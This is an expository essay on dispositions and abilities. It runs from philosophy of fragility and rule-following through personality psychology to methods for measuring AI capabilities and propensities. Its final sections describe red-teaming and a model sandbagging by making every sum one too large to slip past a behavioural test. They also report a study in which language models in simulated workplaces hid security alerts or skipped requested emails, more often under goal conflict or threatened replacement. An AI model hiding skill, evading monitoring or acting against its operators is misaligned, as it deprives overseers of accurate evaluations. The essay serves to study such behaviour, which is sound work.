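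Engineers routinely make such duplicates of software. A copy of a trained program can immediately do what the original learned to do, which Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention as an advantage that artificial systems have over people. The copy's ability also counts against the idea that a thing must itself have practised to have an ability.

### Are abilities dispositions at all?

Even if learning does not separate abilities from fragility, something else might. In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. This analysis has the same weakness as the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. An acrobat on a rocking boat would fall if she tried to do a handstand, but she still has the ability to do one.

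Michael Fara called such abilities "masked", by analogy with the packed glass. In 2008 he proposed that a person has an ability to do something in certain circumstances if they are *disposed* to do it when they try in those circumstances. A person can then keep the disposition while the boat rocks, just as the glass stays fragile while it is packed.

*Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses a harder case, in which Betty is in a coma. Betty would raise her arm if she tried, because she could try only if she were awake. But she seems unable to raise it now. Fara replied that nothing has a disposition to respond to a stimulus it cannot undergo. He said, for example, that a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, since nobody can drop it. Clarke objected in 2009 that, by this reasoning, salt would stop being soluble if someone sealed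 it in an unbreakable container.

Vihvelin answers that the ability to raise one's arm may involve several dispositions, including one to form intentions in response to desires, and that Betty lacks some of them. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma could leave all these dispositions in place and only prevent anything from triggering them. They conclude that, in at least one important sense, having an ability requires being able to start the action. A glass, by contrast, can be fragile without being able to get itself struck.

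Clarke also found counterexamples to the definition Vihvelin published in 2013. Like Lewis's, it depends on what would happen if the person kept the causal basis of the ability while trying. Suppose the nerves to Sam's right arm are connected so loosely that trying to lift it would disconnect them. He would succeed if they stayed connected, so the definition seems to imply that he is able to lift his arm. By the same reasoning, a soft-boiled egg is disposed to bounce when dropped, because it would bounce if it kept its shape.

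The definition also leaves out the ability to make a particular decision, because people do not usually try to decide before they decide. That ability is central to the debate about free will.

Vetter argues in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that trying is the wrong stimulus even for many everyday actions. People scratch their noses without trying to, and a cyclist on a wet road makes dozens of small movements without intending each one. Trying can even get in the way. Someone who walks gracefully may become stiff when they try to, and a fine poet may try for days at a desk without success and then think of a poem while washing up.

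Fara allowed for indirect ways of trying. He could not fall asleep by willing it, but doing long division in his head often worked. Perhaps the poet can likewise try to write a poem by doing the dishes. Vetter replies that this makes abilities too easy to have. Swimming lessons would help a non-swimmer swim, but that does not mean the non-swimmer can swim already. Allowing indirect ways of trying also does not explain why the poet fails at her desk, since sitting down to write is surely a way of trying to write.

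Another view, which goes back to Ryle, is that an ability is a disposition to do something *well* when one does it at all. On this view, the poet has the ability because her poems are good, however they come to her. Vetter thinks this view also has serious counterexamples. She has argued elsewhere that dispositions do not need a stimulus, but she does not think her own view of dispositions explains abilities any better.

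Most of these objections do not depend on learning. Betty's coma would be as much of a problem if people could raise their arms from birth. The objections suggest that abilities differ from fragility because agents have some control over when to use them, which is a separate matter from how they acquired them.

The free will debate also depends on which ability is in question. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) describes Sally, who can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has a "global" ability to sing, because she can do it in many circumstances, but lacks the "local" ability to sing in front of her aunt. An opponent of Vihvelin can agree that people have global abilities they are not using and still deny that anyone could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances.

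### Which programs have abilities?

Kasirzadeh and McGeer use McGeer's distinctions to separate two kinds of AI. One kind is the rule-based program, which follows instructions that people wrote. An early example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what users typed. A rule-based chess program that loses to a strategy will keep losing to it, because losing does not change its rules. Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that such programs have only object-like dispositions, however complicated their behaviour.

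In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think systems trained this way acquire something like abilities. The simpler systems, which learn to balance a pole or find their way through a maze, have something like habits, while more advanced ones have something closer to skills. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call all these abilities "blended" because the abilities do not fit the human pattern.

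Learned dispositions in people and machines differ in upkeep and reliability. A pianist has to keep practising, whereas a trained network can sit unused for a year and perform just as before. A program does not get tired or bored, but a simple one may fail when conditions differ from its training in small ways that would not trouble a person. In the terms Kasirzadeh and McGeer use for dogs, such a program's disposition is strong but not robust.

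The point about upkeep is a problem for their classification. If abilities differ from fragility because they are lost without exercise, a network that has finished training resembles a learner only in how it acquired its properties. It keeps them without exercise, so it is more like toughened glass, which also keeps the properties its manufacture gave it.

Current language models are also a mixed case. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use them, but a model can adapt within a conversation. If a user asks it to write dates with the day first, it can do so for the rest of that conversation. A new conversation starts without that correction unless the system has stored it in a memory file.

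| Bearer | Where the disposition comes from | After long disuse | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Its structure | Stays | No learning |
| Dog that sits on command | Repetition and reward | Fades | Keeps the habit up |
| Mountaineer | Training and experience | Fades | Revises the skill |
| Rule-based chess program | Its programmers | Stays | None |
| Language model with fixed weights | Training | Stays | None on the weights |
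| Language model with its conversation or memory file | Training and earlier exchanges | Stays while the text is kept | Later answers can change |

Whether a language model is still learning therefore depends on what counts as the bearer of the disposition. If the bearer is the fixed model, the user's correction is part of the stimulus, because the model was always disposed to put the day first after reading such a request. If the bearer is the model together with its conversation, the correction changes the bearer. An agent like the Smallville party planner, which consults its own records, fits Ryle's description of a learner fairly well, although its language model does not change.

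Ryle, however, thought skill required more than a change in performance. A good clock keeps time but isn't intelligent, because it only meets a standard. A skilled person also applies the standard by noticing and correcting lapses. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether an artificial system could do this by understanding reasons, though they think sufficiently complex sensitivity to feedback might amount to it.

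### What rule has a learner learned?

A learner can make mistakes, but a glass that survives a blow has not made one. In 1982, Saul Kripke used a puzzle drawn from Wittgenstein to show that this difference is hard to explain in terms of dispositions.

Suppose Don has never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he says 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who claims that by "plus" Don has always meant a different operation, "quus":

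**x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.**

If so, 5 is the answer that fits what Don meant before. All his earlier sums are consistent with both rules. The puzzle resembles Goodman's riddle about "grue", and *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (Kowalenko, 2003) compares both to choosing a curve through a fixed set of points. But Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic assumes we know everything about Don's mind and past behaviour and asks what fact makes it true that he meant plus.

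The obvious answer is that Don was disposed to say 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with it:

- **Finitude.** Addition covers infinitely many numbers, but some are so long that Don would die before he finished reading them. He has no disposition to give their sum, so his dispositions do not exclude a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers.
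- **Error.** Suppose Smith never carries, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he is not adding badly but correctly following some other rule.
- **Normativity.** A disposition concerns what Don *would* say, whereas a rule concerns what he *should* say.

Simon Blackburn answered the problem of finitude by comparing Don with a glass. A glass is disposed to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Perhaps Don's dispositions extend to enormous numbers in a similar way. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but Don would need a vastly larger brain to handle such numbers. With a brain that size, he might also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but that would not show that he has the potential to do so now.

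C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed in 1998 that errors come from finks and masks. Kripke's argument assumes the simple conditional analysis, on which Smith is disposed to say 28 if he would say 28 when asked. Without that assumption, a person can be disposed to give the correct sum and still get it wrong. For example, a sudden noise that makes someone forget to carry is a mask, while a sum so taxing that the person loses their grasp of addition altogether is a fink.

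Handfield and Bird accept this for the noise, which comes from outside, but not for lasting features of the person, such as a poor memory or limited concentration. They compare two people who drink milk without discomfort. Joon cannot digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, while Jim's body makes lactase. Joon is lactose intolerant and the added enzyme masks his intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and that his body masks it.

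Those who accept intrinsic interferers can reject this argument, but they then face what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. Suppose a man with a poor memory adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry and says 456 instead of 466. If he was disposed to give the right answer despite his memory, he was also disposed to give the wrong one because of it. Those who accept intrinsic interferers must explain why the first disposition, and not the second, determines which rule he was following.

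One possible solution is to compare the brain to a pocket calculator. The calculator's ten-digit display limits the sums it can do, but the rule for addition seems to be in the processor, which would not need replacing if someone fitted a longer display and more memory. Part of the brain may play the same role as the processor. Handfield and Bird object that this only moves the problem, because it does not explain why the processor matters more than the processor and memory together. They do not think the problem is insoluble, and suggest that an evolutionary account of what parts of the brain are for might help.

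One might use the purpose of an artificial learner's training to decide what counts as a mistake. A program that developers rewarded for correct sums makes a mistake if it answers 28. But if they rewarded it only for sums of numbers below 57, its rewards fit quus as well as plus. The developers intended it to learn addition, which gives *them* a reason to call the quus answer, 5, a mistake, but the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant addition.

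David Lewis thought part of the answer was that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus, because it treats large and small numbers alike. This matches how people interpret one another, but he developed his idea of naturalness for properties such as electric charge, and it is unclear whether it applies to arithmetic. His answer also does not explain how Don can know what he means without first comparing the two rules.

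### When a test is also a lesson

Ryle's remark that each skilled performance modifies the next applies to tests too, so taking a test can change the skill being tested. Suppose a teacher gives Smith ten sums that require carrying and explains each mistake. Smith begins with a 50% chance of error, and each sum with its explanation halves that chance. On average he will get about nine of the ten right. That 90% overstates his ability at the start, when he would have got half of such sums right, and understates it at the end, when he will almost never make the mistake again.

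The calculation about 300 drops of plastic cups assumed that the breakage rate stayed the same. But a drop can weaken a cup, just as a heavy load can lengthen a crack in a pane, so the rate may rise. Testing a learner can improve or worsen their later performance, since a long examination may give a pupil useful practice or tire them out. If it does both, the effects may cancel out and leave the score level.

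Pupils learn less from a test if the answers are withheld, though they can still improve by practising. Testing many similar pupils once each avoids this problem, but shows only how such pupils do on average. With a language model whose weights are fixed, testers can start a new conversation for every question, with no stored memory, so that each question goes to the model in the same state. No teacher can do this with a pupil.

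These results would describe the model at the start of a conversation, and might not predict well how an agent behaves after a week of adding to its memory file. To test that agent, testers could save a copy of the file and restore it before each question. If developers then use the model's mistakes to train it further, the weights change as well. A better score on the same questions may mean only that the model has learned those answers, so the developers would need new questions to check whether it has learned anything more general.

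## How much behaviour does it take to show a person's character?

Nobody can reset a person between tests, so psychologists have looked for lasting traits, such as honesty or shyness, by observing many people in many settings and checking how well conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another.

### Chances to cheat

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one kind of test, they secretly copied pupils' exam answers before returning the papers for the pupils to mark, so that the researchers could detect any changes. In other tests, children could peep during a game they were meant to play with their eyes shut, or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

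The average correlation between tests was about .23. A correlation is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .23 means that a child who was more honest than most on one test has only about a 57% chance of being more honest than most on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that the children had separate habits of behaving honestly in particular situations, rather than a general trait of honesty.

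Time's *Cheater Children* describes May's tests of 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Only 3% cheated while teachers watched closely, but pupils passed notes when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. Good behaviour under close supervision was weak evidence of honesty, because nearly all the pupils showed it.

Results for other traits were similar. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys at a summer camp. To measure how outgoing the boys were, Newcomb collected daily records of their behaviour in 21 situations, including how much they talked at meals and how often they played alone. The average correlation between their behaviour in different situations was about .14.

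### One act or the average?

Walter Mischel drew on such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), a famous criticism of trait psychology. Mischel (2009) recalls that he had already faced the same difficulty in predicting behaviour when he helped select the first Peace Corps volunteers.

Psychologists had assumed that a conscientious person would act more conscientiously than other people in many kinds of situation. Mischel argued that the evidence contradicted this, because people's rank order changed from one situation to the next. Many readers thought he was denying that personality exists. He later said he thought researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places.

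Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers had been looking at too little behaviour. According to course materials from Lumen Learning, he asked 45 students to record details such as phone calls, headaches and hours of sleep for 14 days. One day's records predicted another's poorly, and for hours of sleep the average correlation was only .09. Averages over many days were much more stable, because chance influences tend to cancel out.

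The Spearman–Brown formula, from the early twentieth century, predicts the size of this effect:

**R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]**

Here r is the average correlation between single tests and k is the number of tests. R is the reliability of their total, meaning its expected correlation with the total from another k tests of the same sort. For nine honesty tests that correlate at .23:

**R = (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73**

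A child who was more honest than most on one set of nine tests would have about a 76% chance of being more honest than most on another set of nine. The same children can therefore seem inconsistent from test to test but fairly consistent from set to set.

A long record is much less helpful for predicting a single act, as the same assumptions imply.

| Tests in the total | Correlation with a similar total | Correlation with one new test |
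|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
| 30 | .90 | .45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .48 |

The last column never rises above .48, the square root of .23, because chance and the details of the new test still affect what the child does.

*The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, suggests that people who call someone friendly are usually predicting how that person will act in the long run. Long-run behaviour is what matters when choosing a roommate or an employee, and Epstein's averages are good evidence of it. But a shop owner deciding whether to leave a new cashier alone with the till tonight is predicting one evening's behaviour, and even 30 tests would leave a lot of doubt about that.

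Averaging across tests also changes the stimulus condition, meaning the circumstances in which we expect the person to be honest. "Honest" now means honest on a large enough share of occasions, rather than honest when alone with an answer sheet. Like the proportion analysis of fragility, this definition has the problem that someone must choose which occasions to count. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the new tests are like the old ones, so we can't use it to tell whether nine classroom tests would predict honesty on a tax return.

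### If an adult warns, then aggression

Mischel thought averaging discarded useful information. Suppose one person is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards people who have power over him, and another is the reverse. Their average aggressiveness could be the same. The dog that obeys its master and ignores strangers raised a similar problem.

In 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published a study of a six-week summer camp for children with behaviour problems. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report that observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: teasing or threats from a peer, a friendly approach from a peer, and praise, a warning or a "time out" from an adult.

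Children are generally more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers compared each child with the camp's average for each situation. They then split each child's encounters into two samples and checked whether both gave the same profile of highs and lows. If the remaining variation had been pure chance, the average correlation between the two profiles would have been zero.

| Behaviour | Average correlation between a child's two profiles |
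|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 |
| Compliance | .41 |
| Whining | .28 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 |

One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning. A counsellor who had only seen adults warn these children would have picked out the first as the aggressive one, but would have picked the second after seeing only friendly approaches.

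The patterns were moderately stable for aggression and compliance but only weakly stable for prosocial talk. Since the camp treated behaviour problems, its children may also have had more distinctive patterns than most. But Mischel and Shoda found something similar in data on 63 college students. Those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious had much more stable profiles than the others, with an average correlation near .5, although they were no more consistent across situations.

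These results suggest that "aggressive" is often too vague to predict well what a child will do. "Verbally aggressive when an adult gives a warning" adds the missing stimulus condition. Mischel and Shoda define such conditions by what happens between people, not by place, because an adult can give a warning in a dining hall or on a playground. They also think that a situation depends partly on what it means to the person in it. Including that meaning may make ascriptions more accurate but also makes them harder to test, because an observer can explain away any surprising reaction by supposing that the person saw the situation differently.

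William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. He asked people to report several times a day on behaviour such as how talkative or hard-working they had been. Most people's behaviour varied widely, but each person's average was very stable. In his later work, scores on personality questionnaires predicted average behaviour with correlations between .42 and .56.

Suppose Priya's talkativeness averages 5 on a seven-point scale and Tom's averages 4, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. If their scores follow bell curves, Tom will be more talkative than Priya at about 32% of randomly chosen moments. But if we average 50 independent moments for each of them, Tom will come out ahead less than once in a thousand times.

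Fleeson's distributions cover whatever situations a person meets, not a single stimulus condition, so a stable average could be due partly to stable surroundings. A librarian who is quiet for two weeks may be a quiet person, or may just spend most of the day in a library. Observers would have to see the librarian elsewhere, such as at a party, to tell the difference.

### Essays written to order

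Observers can also mistake the effect of a situation for a sign of a person's character. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read an essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real opinion. Some learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The table shows their average estimates on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

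| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| The instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The students partly allowed for the assignment, since the gap between the two essays fell from about 42 points to 21. But there should have been no gap if the instructor's order fully explained what the writer had written.

Perhaps some students had not noticed or believed that the instructor had chosen the side, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students, in which the essay was a draft speech for a college debate. Readers of the assigned speech for Castro rated the writer's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they understood that the writer had little choice. The attitudes that readers attributed to the writers of the assigned speeches for and against Castro still differed by almost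 18 points. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, again found that people inferred attitudes from assigned speeches, even though the speakers had received a list of ready-made arguments.

Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) replicated it in a much larger test, using essays about the death penalty and 7,197 participants. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, participants rated writers who had to argue for it at 10.98 on average, and writers who had to argue against it at 4.45. This difference of about 1.8 standard deviations is very large, and several other well-known psychological effects did not replicate in the same project. The difference was larger among participants who found the essay persuasive, perhaps because they thought a good argument showed conviction.

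People can learn to allow better for the situation. *Correspondence Bias* found that making information about the situation easier to process helped the people most prone to the bias. In *Perspective taking reduces the correspondence bias*, Gomide, Perez and Pessoa (2024) reduced the bias with brief training in seeing things from another person's point of view, though their study had only 81 participants.

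### Can the inference be rational?

The instructor's order is like a mimic, because it can make someone who dislikes Castro write an essay in favour of him. But the essay is useless as evidence of the writer's views only if everyone was equally likely to obey. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, point out that people often disobey such orders. When Steven Sherman told students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied.

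Suppose 30% of students support Castro. All of his supporters would write the assigned essay in his favour, but only 60% of the other students would. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the writer of such an essay supports Castro is:

**0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 42%**

The essay should raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 42%. But if 98% of the other students would comply, the estimate should stay at about 30%.

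Walker and colleagues use a formula that allows both dispositions and situations to vary in strength:

**log[a / (1 − a)] = s + d**

Here a is the probability of the act, s is the pressure from the situation and d is the strength of the disposition. Their example is a visitor to a museum with a donation jar. If d is 1 and there is no pressure, the visitor has a 73% chance of donating. A watchful attendant who adds 1.5 units of pressure raises this to 92%. A donation under such pressure is weaker evidence of generosity, because less generous people would probably donate too.

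This shows that some inference from an assigned essay is rational, but not that people infer the right amount. Walker and colleagues meant their model to match the general pattern of results, not the exact figures. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick provided more direct evidence in 1995 by repeating the Castro experiment and asking participants how likely various people would be to write the essay. The participants' conclusions were consistent with their own estimates. On average, they expected 85% of people to comply, more than Sherman found. If that comparison is fair, they were not underestimating the power of instructions.

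The usual explanation of the correspondence bias is what Lee Ross called the "fundamental attribution error" in 1977, a general tendency to underestimate the influence of situations and overestimate that of dispositions. Bertram Gawronski's *Theory-based bias correction in dispositional inference* accepts that the bias exists but criticises this explanation. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone, in which participants who already knew a writer's attitude seemed to overestimate the pressure from the situation. Walker and colleagues' model predicts both the correspondence bias and Quattrone's result, because an act is evidence about each of its possible causes unless one of them guarantees it.

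### Do people have character traits at all?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind, and that the fundamental attribution error helps explain why people believe in them. John Doris made a narrower claim in *Lack of Character* (2002), that few people have broad traits, such as compassion that shows reliably in very different situations. This view of character became known as situationism.

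In a 1973 experiment that situationists often cite, John Darley and Daniel Batson had 40 theology students pass a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Hurry made a large difference, but the researchers observed each student only once, so the results don't show that any particular student was inconsistent. Hartshorne and May's repeated tests are better evidence of inconsistency, although Epstein's averages show that such inconsistency is compatible with stable differences between people.

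A defender of character could say that hurry *masked* the students' compassion, as packing masks a glass's fragility. This fits the higher rate of helping among students who had time. But anyone could count as compassionate if a mask could excuse every failure to help. To support the claim about a particular student, an observer would need to see that student help when not in a hurry. A student who is always in a hurry raises the same problem as a processor that always has a fan. The hurry may also come partly from the student's own priorities, in which case Choi would probably deny that it is a mask.

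Doris prefers narrower traits, which he calls local. A child might be honest in exams but not in games, and an observer can learn this by watching a few of each. The camp study supports ascribing such traits. They are useful for prediction, but most people mean more by good character than a list of local traits. Nancy Snow, in *Virtue as Social Intelligence* (2010), used Mischel and Shoda's theory to defend broader traits. If a child sees both an exam and a game as chances to take an unfair advantage, the child may respond to them in the same way, even though they look quite different to an observer.

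Christian Miller argued in *Moral Character* (2013) that most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices. For example, many people are disposed to cheat when it benefits them and they expect to get away with it, but also to limit their cheating so that they can still think of themselves as honest. Such people would behave well under supervision and inconsistently without it, much as the pupils in Manhattan did.

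Virtue ethicists, who base ethics on good character, can accept that mixed traits are common, since many have always thought real virtue is rare. But a person with a mixed trait would, like an honest person, tell the truth on most days, when there is little to gain by lying. A hundred such days are therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a few occasions when the person could have gained a lot by cheating, expected to get away with it, and did not cheat.

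## How are the dispositions of AI systems measured?

AI developers usually report what a model can do as a single number, its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks). But getting easy sums right shows little about a person's skill at arithmetic, just as behaving honestly when there is no temptation shows little about their honesty. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score does not measure a disposition, and they outline a method that would.

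### Capabilities and propensities

On their account, to measure a disposition is to find out how the probability of a behaviour changes with the circumstances:

**p(v | π, θ)**

- v is the behaviour, such as giving the right answer.
- π stands for the features of the context that influence the behaviour, such as the length of a sum.
- θ stands for the properties of the system itself, which testers hold fixed.

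For a wine glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow and θ includes the glass's structure. Testers vary the force and record how often such glasses break, which doesn't require knowing how cracks spread. Voudouris and colleagues think people can likewise measure a model's dispositions without understanding its internal workings.

A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems vulnerable or whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but have little propensity to do so. Some features may be both demands and incentives, since a very long calculation is harder and may also make a model more inclined to give up. The proposal also allows for other kinds of feature, such as the time or tools available.

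A full curve gives a separate result for each force, so it avoids the need to weight different kinds of blow, which the proportion analysis of fragility requires. But a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is "capable of arithmetic" requires a similar decision, because someone has to choose a threshold.

### What a benchmark score hides

Suppose that system A always solves sums with up to three digits and never solves longer ones, while system B solves half of each. Their scores depend on the test:

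| Share of short sums in the test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

Systems A and B get the same score on a test with an even mix of problems, but a person who needs to add five-digit numbers will get no right answers from A and about half from B.

Voudouris and colleagues similarly compare a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, to taking the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the number depends on which indicators were available.

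A benchmark score can still predict performance on a similar mix of problems, just as Epstein's averages predicted people's behaviour in the long run, but it predicts performance on a different mix poorly. The score can also depend on things other than the intended capability, such as the answer format or whether the model saw the questions in training. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, nearly half of which were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing.

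To study propensities, testers often search for prompts that provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. A successful prompt proves that the behaviour is possible. But the prompt may be as unusual as the one angle at which Manley and Wasserman's concrete block breaks, and one success doesn't show how closely ordinary use resembles it.

### Item response theory

Psychologists have a more sophisticated alternative to the average score. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

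**P = exp(θ − b) / [1 + exp(θ − b)]**

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is now a single number for the system's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and a 12% chance when its ability is two units lower.

Voudouris and colleagues object that AI researchers who apply such models usually estimate a question's difficulty (b) and a system's ability from the same table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as difficult because systems fail it, and a system counts as able because it passes questions that others fail. Neither estimate identifies what makes a question hard. Two questions can be equally difficult for unrelated reasons, and researchers can't use b to write a new question of a chosen difficulty.

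The Rasch model also gives the same ability to any two systems that get the same number of questions right on the same test. It would therefore rate A and B as equal on the even mix of sums, although the pattern of their answers would show that the formula fits them badly.

Another objection is that the estimate of a system's capability shifts when researchers add or remove other systems, even though the capability itself does not depend on which other systems are tested. This matters less when the formula fits well, because the differences between systems' estimates should then stay roughly the same.

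These problems come from estimating difficulty from results alone, not from the formula. Psychologists who study memory can predict from theory that some distractions will make a list harder to recall, then use a statistical model to measure how much harder. A variant called the linear logistic test model calculates each question's difficulty, b, from known features of the question, so it can also predict b for new questions.

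### Four steps

The method that Voudouris and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Specify which system the test is about, for example a model with or without its safety filters.
2. Propose which features of the context cause the behaviour to vary.
3. Measure those features before the test and independently of the system's results.
4. Vary them systematically, repeat each test, and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

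They illustrate the steps with arithmetic and honesty but have no results, because they tested no models. For arithmetic, the behaviour is a correct final answer, and the features are the number of steps in the calculation, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying.

The resulting curve could help predict how a model will do on harder problems. Suppose a model solves 98% of two-step problems, 88% of four-step problems and 50% of six-step problems. Its log-odds of success, log[P / (1 − P)], fall by about one for each extra step. If they keep falling at that rate, it will solve about 12% of eight-step problems. We could not make this forecast from the average over the three tests, 79%, alone.

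The forecast depends on the assumption that the trend continues. System A would pass every test of up to three digits and show no sign that it would fail at four. Testers would need some other reason to expect that failure, such as knowledge of how A does sums.

In the honesty example, the behaviour is giving disallowed instructions. The features are how strongly the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. This is an odd measure of honesty, since a model that openly gives disallowed instructions may be telling the truth. It is a better measure of a propensity to break rules.

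Some behaviour is too dangerous to test directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that share the relevant features with the dangerous ones and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. Engineers can check their estimates by breaking similar panes of glass, but nobody can safely check a forecast about a model by letting it design a virus. The extrapolation would therefore rest on a theory that the harmless and dangerous tasks are difficult for the same reasons. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that finding such shared features is the main scientific challenge.

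### What a model would do if it tried

A low success rate is ambiguous, because a model may fail at a task or may not be attempting it. In *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin deal with this by adapting G. E. Moore's idea that people can do what they would do if they tried. Slightly simplified, their definition is:

**A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.**

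The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of selecting each word of the answer. A model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with a better one had the capability all along, much as a glass is still fragile when it is packed in protective material.

A model is "trying" to add, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This does not require a will or a conscious intention. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer, 57, is correct only by coincidence.

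Harding and Sharadin propose a test for such cases. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when someone replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when someone rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that always answers 57 fails the first part. Testers would discard outputs that fail the test and calculate the success rate from the rest.

A model that refuses many requests can have a low success rate overall but a high one when it tries. Suppose a model gets 100 requests to write an insult, refuses 90, and writes an effective insult for nine of the other ten. It succeeds in 9% of all cases but 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not whether it would succeed. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, such training changes a propensity and leaves the capability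 in place. However, the ten requests that the model accepted may have been unusually easy, so its success rate might be lower if it attempted all 100.

A harder case is a model that training has made completely unable to try. "It would succeed if it tried" might still be true, but it seems wrong to say the model can write insults. Betty's coma raised the same problem. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring an action that is available to the model and would typically lead to success.

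Their behavioural test also has trouble with deliberate failure. A model could hide its skill by making every sum one too large. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would pass the test for trying to add, and testers would conclude that it tries and always fails. A faulty model might make the same error. Because the outputs are identical, testers could distinguish the two only with evidence from inside the models or from situations in which the first has no reason to hide its skill. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot settle every such question.

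### Varying the situation

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how features of a situation affect "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts against norms or people's intentions. It tested 23 language models in 11 simulated work environments. In one, a model that filters spam could hide a security alert by marking it as spam. In another, an assistant could fail to send an email its user had asked it to send.

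The researchers varied 12 features independently, with a few exceptions:

- Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. They included whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's, whether the model faced replacement, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything.
- Six were non-strategic, such as instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

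They then fitted a formula to 628,653 runs:

**log[P / (1 − P)] = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂**

P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. The researchers estimated the effects by Bayesian updating. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, and a probability of 50% to 67%.

Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the formula explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. This share did not clearly rise or fall with the models' general ability. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict over goals, had some of the largest effects. When either clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. The models were about as likely to misbehave whether or not it would work. This is some evidence that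 they were not calculating consequences, although they may have missed the cues, which were often subtle.

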